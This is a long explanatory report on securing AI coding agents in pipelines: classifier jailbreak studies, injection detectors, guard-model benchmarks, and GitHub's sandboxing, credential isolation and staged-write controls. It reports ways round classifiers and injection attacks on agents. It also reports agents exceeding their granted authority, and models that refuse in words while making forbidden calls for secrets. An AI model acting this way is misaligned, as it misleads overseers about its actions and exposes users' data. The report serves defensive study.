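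Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first had people try to jailbreak a strict prototype. They invited 405 participants, about 183 of whom were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model with no safety training. After more than 3,000 hours and 113 reports, nobody had found a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to release.

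A second version used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of harmless topics. In an automated test on chemical weapons, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model with refusal training alone, and under 5% of the time once the classifiers were added. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Human testers had attacked only the strict prototype, so the evidence for the second version came from automated attacks.

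One apparent success in the human test came from a mistake in the surrounding software, not from the classifiers. The mistake let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the output.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get past the older design. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question across a harmless-looking codebase and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in substitute words, which look harmless to a classifier that checks only the answer. The new "exchange" classifier therefore checks the answer together with the question.

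That increased the system's compute use by 50%, so the developers added a lightweight first stage that screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the activations that the protected model already produces as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier.

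| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious flaws found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious flaw, defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack got answers to all eight. The final system is clearly much cheaper to run, but it is not clearly more robust than the two middle systems, because a second serious flaw would have put it behind them. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that lacks the probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

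The refusal rate comes from a month in which the classifiers ran alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They would have refused 0.05% of requests, a far lower rate than the false-alarm rates of the guard models above on their benchmarks. The rate is low partly because the classifiers block such a narrow topic. Few people have an innocent need for detailed instructions on making nerve agents, so the text alone is good evidence of misuse.

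Cybersecurity is harder to check. Anthropic explains in its published list that legitimate security testing differs from an attack in its context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A prompt doesn't reliably contain either answer.

Other filters run after the model has responded. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude add a short safety assessment to each of its own conversations, with a priority score for human reviewers. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't account for harm that both miss. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse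 that Anthropic's other checks had missed, but it can't undo what an agent has already done, such as posting a comment.

### Injection detectors

A prompt-injection detector scans what the model is about to read, such as an issue or a web page, for text meant to redirect it. The best-known example is PromptGuard 2, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall. According to *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Meta runs LlamaFirewall in production, and the system also includes a component that inspects an agent's reasoning and another, CodeShield, that looks for insecure code. Anthropic uses a prompt-injection detector in Claude Code's "auto mode".

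These detectors rely on an injection looking different from the text around it. That condition is hard to meet in a bug report, because an honest report also tells the reader to install a certain version, open a file and run a command to reproduce the bug. The detector has to distinguish instructions that a person should follow from instructions meant to take over the agent. Some injections contain no instruction at all, such as the false claim to an issue classifier that a review had already taken place.

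What a guardrail does after detecting a problem can also cause difficulties. LlamaFirewall aborts the agent's run. Mou and colleagues object that this interrupts harmless tasks too, since real material often mixes ordinary instructions with injected ones. On a public repository, anyone could also stop the agent from handling somebody else's bug report by posting an obvious injection as a comment on it.

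### Scanners for secrets and personal data

Scanners for secrets mostly don't use a language model. Many services issue keys with a fixed prefix, length and set of characters, and a scanner such as TruffleHog searches text for those patterns. Email addresses, telephone numbers and payment card numbers are also regular enough to find this way. Names and medical details are too varied, so developers train models to find them. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* also describes Protect, which includes separate trained components for privacy, toxicity and prompt injection.

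A pattern scanner is fast and gives the same result every time. Its false positives tend to be mundane, such as sample keys in a project's documentation. It relies on secrets appearing in their usual form, as a key that an agent prints by accident almost always does. But an attacker who controls the agent can ask for the key in another form, which the pattern will not match.

Redaction suits this kind of filter because the scanner identifies the exact characters to remove and doesn't have to block the whole comment. In Aikido's demonstration against Google's workflow, a scanner between the agent and the public issue could have removed the keys if they were in plain form.

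### Filters in the example repository

For the agent that labels issues and reviews pull requests, a content filter is most useful just before a comment becomes public. It can block abusive language, remove links to unknown sites and redact credentials. Comments are short, a mistake does little harm, and a maintainer can restore a comment that the filter wrongly blocked.

Incoming issues are also worth checking, but most alarms will be false, so a filter that closes suspicious issues would mainly close real bug reports. It makes more sense for the filter to withhold suspicious issues from the agent and leave them for a person to read.

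GitHub's product for agentic workflows includes a filter of this general kind. The agent has read-only permissions and stages its writes. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a separate job that examines the proposed comments, issues and code changes before jobs with write permissions apply them. The check is on by default in any workflow that uses staged writes.

The examination consists of prompting a language model with the agent's output, any patch to the code, and the workflow's source, which gives the model some idea of what the agent was supposed to do. The model returns a separate yes or no for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious changes to the code. A single yes fails the workflow and cancels every write. A crash or network error in the detection job has the same effect, so an attacker can't get past the check by making it fail.

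This is still a content filter, although it runs in a pipeline and checks patches as well as prose. Separating the jobs is an action control, and it denies the agent write permissions even when the filter is wrong.

The verdict is only yes or no, so maintainers can't adjust a threshold. If they get too many false alarms, GitHub advises them to refine the prompt with specific exclusions, but its guide gives no error rates to help them judge the result. By default, the check uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misled the agent could also mislead the check, particularly if the agent copied that text into its output. Maintainers can choose a different engine or add ordinary tools such as TruffleHog, which doesn't follow instructions in the text it scans.

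The guide also includes sample code for adding Llama Guard 3 as an extra check. As of April 2026, the code let the agent's output through if the guard model's reply contained the word "safe". Llama Guard's normal verdict on harmful text is "unsafe", which also contains "safe", so the check would have passed text that Llama Guard had flagged as harmful. Maintainers can catch such a fault by testing a new filter on text it should block before they rely on it.

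## Why is approving the words not the same as approving the action?

A command's text leaves out most of what determines whether it is safe, so a command that is routine in one repository can do serious damage in another.

### One push, two repositories

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the company's private repository. The agent edits the code, adds a settings file that the tests need, and proposes `git push origin main`. This ordinary command sends the new commits on `main` to whatever server the local Git settings call `origin`. The settings file lists the addresses of internal servers, but the push is harmless because the five colleagues who can read the repository already know them.

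The next day the developer asks for the same fix in the company's public repository. The agent makes the same edits, adds the same file and proposes the same command. This time the push makes the server list visible to everyone. Deleting the file afterwards may not help, because other people could already have copied it.

| What decides whether the push is safe | Where the answer is | Routine | Ruinous |
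|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the destination | The repository's settings on GitHub | Five colleagues | Everyone |
| What the push sends | The commits | A bug fix | A bug fix and a customer list |
| Whose branch it changes | The project's history and habits | One the agent made for this task | The one that releases come from |
| What the user authorised | The conversation | "Fix it and push" | "Show me the fix first" |

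A filter that reads only the command gets identical input on both days, so it has to return the same result. It either allows both pushes, making the second a false negative, or blocks both, making the first a false positive. Better training can't fix this, because the input doesn't show how the pushes differ. Showing the filter the changed files as well would help with the second row of the table but not the others.

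Agents have made this mistake in practice, as in the screenshot leaks that Wang, Alam and colleagues recorded.

### Authority used and authority granted

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that developers made a "category error" when they applied refusal, the main safety method for chatbots, to agents.

On this account, harmful content is harmful because of the output alone, so disinformation does the same damage whoever asked for it. But whether an action is harmful can depend on what the user authorised. If auth(*a*) is the authority that an action *a* exercises and *A* is the authority the user granted, the action is over-privileged when auth(*a*) ⊄ *A*, meaning that it exercises some power the user did not grant. On the first day, the push used only the power the developer had granted, which was to change a private repository. On the second day, the push also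 published internal information, which nobody had authorised.

An action can also be harmful because of where the instruction came from. *AIRGuard* (2026) calls one form of this "authority confusion", in which an agent treats text that an attacker has influenced as sufficient reason to act. For example, an email address can be valid and appear in a document the agent is reading, but belong to someone who should not receive the message. The instruction to email that person may sound like routine setup, debugging or compliance work.

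Li and Zhao object to refusal because it is all or nothing. Usually the safe course is to do the task with less power, for example by fixing the bug and leaving the settings file out of the commit. They would replace refusal with least privilege, enforced by a check outside the model that compares each action with what the user granted.

Li and Zhao make a related criticism of safety tests, which mostly record whether a model refused malicious requests and complied with harmless ones. Such a test gives the same score to two agents that complete the same harmless task, even if one used a tool limited to a single folder and the other used a tool that could reach the whole account. Li and Zhao would separately score whether the agent did the task, stayed within its authority, and ignored injected instructions.

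### Do the premises hold?

The formal point is correct, but it applies only to judgements based on the output alone. Li and Zhao also say that the granted authority is "absent from the text the model sees", but that text often gives at least a partial account of what the user granted. An agent normally reads the user's request and the project's standing instructions, and Codex also gives its model a description of which files and network addresses it can access.

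*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,543 requests involving email, online shopping and files. Each request came with a full list of tools and a "skill", a document that explains how to do a type of task and what scope is allowed. With no attacker involved, the models went beyond the smallest set of tools sufficient for the task in 44% to 61% of cases. In the worst setting, where the skill document stated what was permitted, the failure rate reached 96%.

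The models exceeded a limit they could read, which is a good reason to enforce limits outside the model. However, the benchmark is designed to tempt models, since its broader tools need fewer details from them, and it counts any tool outside the minimum set as a failure.

Li and Zhao also cite this study for the claim that models almost always err towards more power and abstain in under 1.5% of cases. That doesn't match the study's results on choosing tools, where four of the ten models gave empty or unusable answers to between 4% and 23% of requests.

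Training a model to resist prompt injection can make it less safe as well as less able to complete tasks. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) compares models with and without such training on 97 multi-step tasks. One defence, SecAlign, cut the share of tasks completed from 50.5% to 1.0% for Mistral-7B and from 86.6% to 63.9% for Llama-3-8B. In a separate test built to avoid obvious trigger words, both defended models also refused fewer attacks than the undefended versions.

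These are small models, though, and the newest defence in the study, Meta SecAlign, did far less damage. It was trained on the slightly later Llama-3.1-8B and completed 85.6% of the tasks, so the training did not ruin the agent in this case. It did refuse fewer attacks than its undefended base model, 68.0% against 79.6%, which still supports the claim that a defence can backfire. Li and Zhao's most dramatic figure, a rise in timeouts "from 13% to as high as 99%", compares different models. The 13% is for undefended Llama and the 99% is for defended Mistral, which already timed out on 49.5% of tasks without the defence.

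Their boldest conclusion is that developers cannot build action safety into a model's weights, but other researchers are trying to. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a training method that rates every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, including changing data, running code, reading secrets and reaching outside the environment. Reviewers set sufficient levels for each task, and the agent loses reward for exceeding them. A blocked attempt still counts against the agent.

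Training of this kind could plausibly teach an agent to prefer narrower tools. But it can't provide information such as whether the current repository is public, so the agent would still need to look that up or have something else check.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Another weakness of refusal training in agents is that a model's tool calls can contradict its words. An early demonstration came from *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025), which introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. The underlying models refused harmful instructions in chat. But when people reworded the requests, a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of the 100 tasks, and one built on o1-preview pursued 63.

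That result compares a chatbot with an agent, whereas *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) looked for the contradiction within a single run. It tested six models in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each domain had four or five simulated tools and seven scenarios in which a user tried to obtain data the model should not touch, mostly with known jailbreak techniques. In two further scenarios, the user made legitimate requests.

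They ran every scenario with three versions of the instructions, two wordings of the request and three levels of monitoring, and repeated each combination three times. After removing errors, they had 17,420 results, of which 13,533 came from the illegitimate requests.

A fixed rule, not another model, determined whether a tool call was forbidden. In most domains, any call to a data-access tool counted as forbidden, because the tools' descriptions stated that they gave access to sensitive data. In pharmaceuticals and infrastructure, the rule also depended on what the call requested, so requesting a summary of side effects was allowed but requesting patient records was not. A forbidden call counted even if the monitoring blocked it. A run counted as a refusal in words if the model's final message contained refusal language and none of the personal data planted in the tools. The "GAP" rate is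 the share of runs with both a refusal in words and a forbidden call.

The neutral instructions told the model to use its tools to help the user. The safety version also told it to check whether each action was authorised and, if a request seemed to break privacy rules, to explain its reasons instead of calling tools. The third version encouraged it to call tools freely.

| Model | Forbidden call, neutral | Forbidden call, safety version | GAP, neutral | GAP, safety version | GAP, tools encouraged |
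|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

Every model made fewer forbidden calls when given safety instructions, but five of the six still made at least one in more than a quarter of runs. The models' words also still contradicted their actions in 219 runs, or about 5% of those with safety instructions.

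The GAP rate is low for most models partly because they seldom refused. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more useful to someone who reads an agent's final message to find out what happened. When models were encouraged to use tools, this share was 79% for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Claude. When they were given safety instructions, it ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

Some of these cases are less serious than they sound, because the tool calls come before the final message and a model may have fetched a record, then refused to pass it on because of what it contained. Cartagena and Teixeira count the call itself as the violation, since a real database would already have received the query. That is also reasonable for a pipeline, where a push or a deletion takes effect whatever the agent writes afterwards.

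The ranking of models is less reliable than it looks, because Claude used no tools in 74% of its neutral runs and so could not make a forbidden call in them. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models made a forbidden call at least three-quarters of the time. Newer versions of all six have since been released, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products.

DeepSeek took an overeager action on one of the legitimate requests, with no attacker involved. Asked only to check one logging setting, it found the setting and then requested the entire configuration, including secrets.

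Cartagena and Teixeira also tested an action control that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the control, although the study could have missed a change smaller than about 10 percentage points. But under neutral instructions, the share of runs that both made a forbidden call and revealed personal data fell for every model, by 6 to 31 points.

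In one run, Claude correctly recognized in its reasoning that the request was a jailbreak. It then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and made calls for four production secrets. The control was on and blocked the calls, but they would have gone through in the unmonitored version of the test.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, found the same split in separate tests, where some agents kept proposing unsafe actions after refusing. Cartagena and Teixeira suspect that safety training mostly shapes text and only partly affects which tools an agent chooses. Their tests measure behaviour, so they can't confirm that explanation.

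### How guard models score on tool calls

If a model's own refusals are unreliable, a separate guard model could check its tool calls. Two studies compare guards built for content with guards built for agents.

Mou and colleagues built TS-Bench, a test of single steps, from logs of agents working through existing safety benchmarks. Each item contains the user's request, the agent's steps so far, the available tools and the next proposed call. The guard has to judge that call before it is executed. In the part from AgentHarm, many user requests are harmful. In the part from AgentDojo, the users' tasks are harmless office work, banking, travel or chat, but some of the material the agent reads contains injected instructions.

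*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used both parts and added three benchmarks in which the guard judges a completed run. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe items caught and the share of alarms that are correct. A low value for either share lowers the score sharply. For example, a guard that catches only 10% of unsafe items scores 18, even if 90% of its alarms are correct.

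| Model | Type | Steps, harmful requests | Steps, injected instructions | Whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Content guard | 82 | 26 | 16 |
| Qwen3Guard | Content guard | 77 | 0 | 19 |
| ProGuard | Content guard | 82 | 10 | 33 |
| ShieldAgent | Agent guard | 70 | 61 | 79 |
| TS-Guard | Agent guard | 76 | 84 | 58 |
| StepGuard | Agent guard | 75 | 93 | 83 |
| GPT-5.4 | General model | 76 | 90 | 84 |

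The content guards work as well as any other guard when the user's request is harmful, because the wording reveals the harm. They fail when the request is harmless but the agent's next call is dangerous because of how it relates to that request.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, hides this failure. In Mou and colleagues' results, Qwen3Guard judged 70.6% of the AgentDojo calls correctly, slightly below the 71.1% that a guard would have scored by approving every call.

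Some models make the opposite mistake and flag safe calls. GPT-4o flagged all 352 unsafe calls in that set, but also about 540 of the 868 safe ones. It seems to have reacted to an injection anywhere in the log, rather than checking whether the next call obeyed it. Agent guards can also flag too much. AgentDoG, which Zheng and colleagues tested, recognised 98.8% of unsafe actions but only 26.5% of safe ones.

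To address this problem, StepGuard was trained on simulated runs that were identical up to one risky step and then continued in three ways: the agent took the unsafe action, refused it, or found a safe alternative. The training data also included harmless tasks that used the same tools, so the guard couldn't learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. In a comparison at an early stage of training, adding these tasks raised the F1 score on harmful requests from 69 to 75.

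Zheng and colleagues then used StepGuard to guard a working agent. Injections succeeded in 1.2% of attempts on AgentDojo and 9.3% on AgentDyn, a more varied benchmark. Averaged over the two, the success rate was 77% lower than without a guard, and the agent completed almost as many harmless tasks. On AgentHarm, the completion rate for harmless tasks fell much more, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

A guard's response to an unsafe call also affects how much useful work the agent gets done. Mou and colleagues tested TS-Guard with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo. Under attack, the agent completed 21% of its tasks when an alarm ended the run, and 43% when the guard instead explained the problem to the agent and let it continue. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time either way.

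These results come from the guards' own developers, and AgentDojo has no code repositories. A guard that does well on bank transfers could still wrongly allow or block a push to a repository.

### Can better models or better filters close the gap?

Newer models may fall for fewer injections. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, did well when Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated known incidents. But an attacker on a public repository can study the agent and try new wording. The same model also did harm in sessions without an attacker, so resisting injection doesn't stop an agent from overreaching on its own.

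A more direct solution is to give the filter the context it lacks. In the push example, the pipeline can look up on GitHub whether the repository is public and who else has worked on the branch, then pass this information to the model that judges the command. GPT-5.4 and StepGuard scored well, which suggests that a capable model can use such context. The content guards' scores suggest that context isn't enough for a guard trained to look for harmful wording.

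The facts also have to come from a source that the attacker can't edit. If the filter relies on the agent's summary to determine whether a repository is private, and an attacker has misled the agent about this, the filter will use the same false information.

A filter with all this information has become an action classifier, and some of its decisions no longer need a model. For example, a fixed rule can block a push once the pipeline has identified the repository as public. It is harder to write a rule for what the user meant to authorise, so Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to compare proposed actions with the user's request.

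Some of the harm in a pipeline is in the text itself. A review comment can contain an insult or a working key, and a content filter can catch both. Li and Zhao count leaked secrets as harmful content. But a key isn't harmful everywhere, since the harness has to send one to the model's provider on every call. A filter on public comments works well because everything that passes through it becomes public, so the text is enough to decide what to block.

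### Assuming that some injections will succeed

In December 2025, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an argument for designing systems as if prompt injection cannot be fully prevented. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, starts from the comparison many security professionals make between the two attacks.

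In an SQL injection, a visitor types text into a website's form and the database runs part of it as a command. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token from everything in the prompt, whether a maintainer or a stranger wrote it. Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking which part is data, makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the data only as data.

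David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks the risk with language models may never fully go away, so designers should limit the damage an attack can do as well as its likelihood. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may not be a good place to use a language model.

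He therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to constrain those tools with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. He is wary of filters that block known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts and defenders may detect them from the early failures.

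The NCSC has since applied similar thinking to agents. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions, it published interim advice ahead of formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access.

Under a rule David C passes on from an online discussion, a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. In the example repository, an agent reading a stranger's issue would have no access to secrets and couldn't change code. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the agent from labelling the issue, because GitHub doesn't let strangers apply labels. Allowing the agent to label issues is therefore an exception, which a staged write keeps small because the agent only suggests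 the label.

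## Which limits can a pipeline enforce without judging what the agent says?

Much like the NCSC, GitHub assumes that agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows, its system for pipeline agents, will try to read and change things they shouldn't, contact outside addresses and misuse the channels they do have. Most of the system's protection therefore comes from fixed rules, which work the same way whether or not an attacker controls the agent.

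To use the system, a maintainer writes a Markdown file with settings at the top and a plain-English description of the task below. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow with several jobs, only some of which use a model. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the system became generally available on 28 October 2026, after previews in February and June.

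Suppose the maintainers of the example repository rebuild their agent on this system, and a stranger opens an issue that contains an injection. Some limits apply before the agent can read the issue. The others determine how much harm the stranger can do if the agent obeys the injection.

### Who can start the agent

The compiled workflow begins with a job that contains no agent. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, this job checks the role of the person who triggered the event, and GitHub skips all later jobs if that person lacks the required role.

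Pull requests from forks don't start the agent by default. The workflow compares the source repository with the one receiving the changes, and doesn't run if they differ. GitHub's *Fork Support* explains how maintainers can allow a particular fork, every fork owned by one organisation or, with a single asterisk, every fork.

Organisations can set similar limits on all their GitHub Actions workflows, with or without an agent. In June, GitHub (2026) announced rules that restrict which people, roles, apps and events can trigger a workflow. An organisation can use them to prohibit the risky `pull_request_target` trigger. The rules also let a project accept code from someone without letting them run its pipeline. Otherwise, anyone with write access can trigger workflows, according to GitHub's *workflow execution protections*.

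If strangers can't start the agent, they can't redirect it by opening an issue, however cleverly they word it. But an agent that labels new issues has to start for strangers, or it won't help most of the people it's meant to help. The maintainers therefore have to relax the role check for new issues. They can keep the block on forks and start each review of an outsider's pull request themselves, though this adds some delay.

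Letting strangers start the agent also lets them run up the model bill. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to running agents on public repositories, recommends capping the number of runs in a set period. Each run also has a default spending limit ($10, according to Rojas), but a hundred junk issues could still cost up to $1,000 without the cap on runs. The cap would also leave some issues unlabelled if a bad release led to a burst of real bug reports.

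### What the agent can read

Limiting who can start a run doesn't limit whose text the agent reads. A maintainer might ask the agent to summarise a discussion where a stranger has already posted a prompt injection.

GitHub addresses this with integrity filtering, which selects material by who wrote it and who has vetted it. The agent's requests for issues and comments go through a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. According to GitHub, the gateway assigns a trust level to each item it retrieves. It removes items below the workflow's minimum before the model sees them.

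| Trust level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators; pull requests that don't come from forks; recognised bots; everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Content from people who have contributed code before, or are doing so for the first time |
| None | Content from people with no history in the project |
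| Blocked | Content from accounts that the maintainers have blocked |

Public repositories have a default minimum of "approved", and private ones have no filter unless maintainers set one. Maintainers can make exceptions by listing trusted users or by adding a label that raises a particular issue to "approved". Another label lowers an item to "none" and overrides any promotion, and a block on an author overrides everything else.

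Rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker here, because the gateway ignores the wording. But the method depends on the maintainers, as GitHub Next acknowledges in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything posted from it counts as approved.

Maintainers can also approve an injection by accident. An optional setting treats a thumbs-up or a heart from a project member as approval. With this setting on, a maintainer who gives a bug report a thumbs-up approves all of its text for the agent, including any hidden instructions like those Nakibly and Babo found.

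The filter clearly makes the labelling agent less useful. At the default level, the agent would see issues from project members and almost nobody else. GitHub's guide recommends "unapproved" for this kind of work and says the resulting agent sees all incoming content, but by the filter's own definitions it still misses content from people at "none". Someone is at "none" if they have never contributed code and have no other tie to the project, which probably describes many of the people who report bugs.

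The labelling agent therefore needs the lowest setting, which filters out only blocked accounts. The reviewing agent can keep a higher setting and wait for a maintainer to approve each outside pull request with a label. This difference is a good reason to split the example's single agent into two workflows.

A separate step cleans the text of the issue or comment that started the run. It shortens very long text, removes links to unlisted sites and stops mentions of user names from sending notifications. None of these changes removes an injection written in plain words. The step even keeps the words of HTML comments, which GitHub hides from human readers, and replaces only their angle brackets with parentheses.

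### Which credentials the agent holds

In an ordinary GitHub Actions job, an agent with a shell can find the job's secrets in environment variables and configuration files, as can other programs on the runner. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs the agent in a container, isolated from those programs, and gives most of the credentials to other components.

| Credential | Holder |
|---|---|
| Key for the language model | A proxy that forwards the agent's requests to the model's provider |
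| Keys for outside tools | The MCP gateway |
| Read access to the repository | The agent's job |
| Write access to the repository | Separate jobs that start after the agent has finished |

A hijacked agent can't publish a key it never had, so the leak in Aikido's demonstration would have exposed nothing. But the agent can still use the model key through the proxy, and GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't reliably distinguish the agent from other code in the same container. An attacker who runs code there could make model calls at the project's expense until the run ends or reaches its spending limit, but couldn't take the key and use it later.

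Short-lived credentials limit the damage when a key leaks. Unlike GitHub's automatic token, Cline's npm token stayed valid after its job ended, and someone used it to publish a release eight days after Khan publicly described the flaw. A token that expired with its job would have been useless by then. Expiry doesn't help during the job, however, and the deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds. Short-lived credentials also require an outside service that can issue a new one for each run.

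A token's reach matters as much as its lifetime. By default, an agentic workflow can't read other repositories. To allow this, maintainers must create a personal access token that covers those repositories and add it to the workflow, according to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed that an issue opened in a public repository could make a workflow with read access across an organisation publish private code. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) treated this as a flaw in the product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) treated it as a misconfiguration.

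When GitHub Next described integrity filtering, the system tracked data from private repositories but couldn't stop it from leaking into others. The 1 October version of GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) adds a default block on data flows from private repositories to public places, including public logs. Maintainers can opt out, but the workflow then won't compile in the compiler's "strict mode". Outside that mode, the compiler only gives a warning. According to Rojas, the October release also added "enclaves" meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

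The specification applies the default block to "private workflows". It is unclear whether that includes a public repository's workflow if the workflow holds a token for private repositories. Maintainers who don't need the agent to read other repositories can avoid the question by not giving it the token.

### Which tools the agent can use

A tool allowlist names the tools an agent can call, and the system refuses all others. GitHub's example allows an agent to read issues, list commits and search code, but not to delete the repository or change the rules that protect its branches. The refusal doesn't depend on why the agent made the call, so it works equally well against a prompt injection and a mistake.

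The gateway also isolates tools from each other. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* requires any tool server that runs on the same machine to have its own container, so a malicious package like postmark-mcp can't read another tool's memory. It can still misuse whatever the agent sends it, which is how postmark-mcp copied users' email.

An allowlist only helps if someone writes a short one. In version 1.14.0 of the gateway specification, all of a server's tools are available unless the maintainers list the ones they want. Even a short list can allow too much if each tool accepts almost any argument. The four kinds of command in Aikido's test were enough to publish the agent's keys. A shell is the extreme case, because that one tool can run almost any program on the machine.

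It is safer to give the agent narrow tools and let the system supply the sensitive arguments. In the October specification, a tool for commenting on issues posts by default to the issue that started the run. The issue number comes from GitHub's record of the event, and the agent can't change it. This closes the gap in Google's example workflow, which accepted the number from the model. Maintainers can let the agent choose the issue, but they have to enable this in the settings.

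Narrow tools take more work to set up. Maintainers often can't predict every tool a task will need, and GitHub's list of common failures includes agents that stop because a required tool is missing from the configuration. The list of tools is easy to write for an agent that only labels issues. An agent that fixes bugs has to build and test the project, which is hard without something close to a shell.

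### Which files and addresses the agent can reach

Once an agent can run arbitrary programs, the sandbox matters more than the list of tools. GitHub attaches the agent's container to a private network and routes its web traffic through a proxy, which drops any connection to a domain that isn't on a permitted list. Before the agent starts, the setup program gives up its ability to change the network rules, so the agent doesn't inherit it.

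The maintainers can list individual domains or add ready-made groups, such as the sites from which Python projects download packages. The labelling agent needs access to hardly any domains, but the reviewing agent needs some if it runs the project's tests, because the tests may depend on packages from elsewhere.

File access involves a harder compromise, which GitHub calls a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility". A coding agent needs compilers and other programs that are already on the runner. Copying them all into the container would duplicate a lot of setup and require more network access. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to some of the runner's system folders. The agent can use the installed version of Python, for example, but can't replace it with a tampered one. In this mode it can still write to the runner's home and temporary folders.

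The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even if the attacker runs arbitrary code inside the container. They could fail if the operating system, the container software or the firewall has an exploitable flaw. For more protection, maintainers can now run the agent in a micro-VM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. GitHub did not design these limits to stop covert channels, which smuggle information through side effects such as timing.

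Another weakness of a network allowlist is that it checks where data is going but not why. If a permitted site accepts uploads from strangers, an attacker can use it to receive stolen data. GitHub's system uses the same list to decide which links may appear in the text that the agent reads, so adding a domain for one download also permits links to it.

Coding agents that run on developers' own machines have similar sandboxes, but what the sandboxes cover varies. GitHub made one generally available for its agent, Copilot, in October. According to GitHub (2026), it can limit which files commands read or change, and their access to the internet, the local network and stored GitHub credentials. It can also cover local MCP servers where the software supports it, and a company can impose settings that its developers can't weaken. The Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell, and Claude Code's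 pipeline version starts without a shell.

These differences matter when maintainers move an agent from a laptop to a pipeline. A rule that confines the shell does not restrict an outside tool with its own network connection. GitHub Agentic Workflows routes both through the same firewall and gateway, so it is stronger than a shell sandbox alone but harder to configure.

### How changes reach the repository

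Even an agent with no secrets and no internet access could do harm if it could write to the repository directly. GitHub therefore makes it stage its writes. If the agent decides that a new issue needs the label "bug", the following happens:

1. The agent calls a tool for adding labels. A small server beside it checks that the request has the right fields and adds a line to a file. The agent receives a success message, although nothing on GitHub has changed.
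2. The agent finishes. Its job uploads the file to GitHub's storage and ends.
3. The threat-detection job examines the file and can stop the run.
4. A new job with permission to edit issues downloads the file. It checks the requests again, counts them, cleans any text they contain, removes links to unlisted domains and confirms that the target repository is permitted.
5. If everything passes, the job applies the label.

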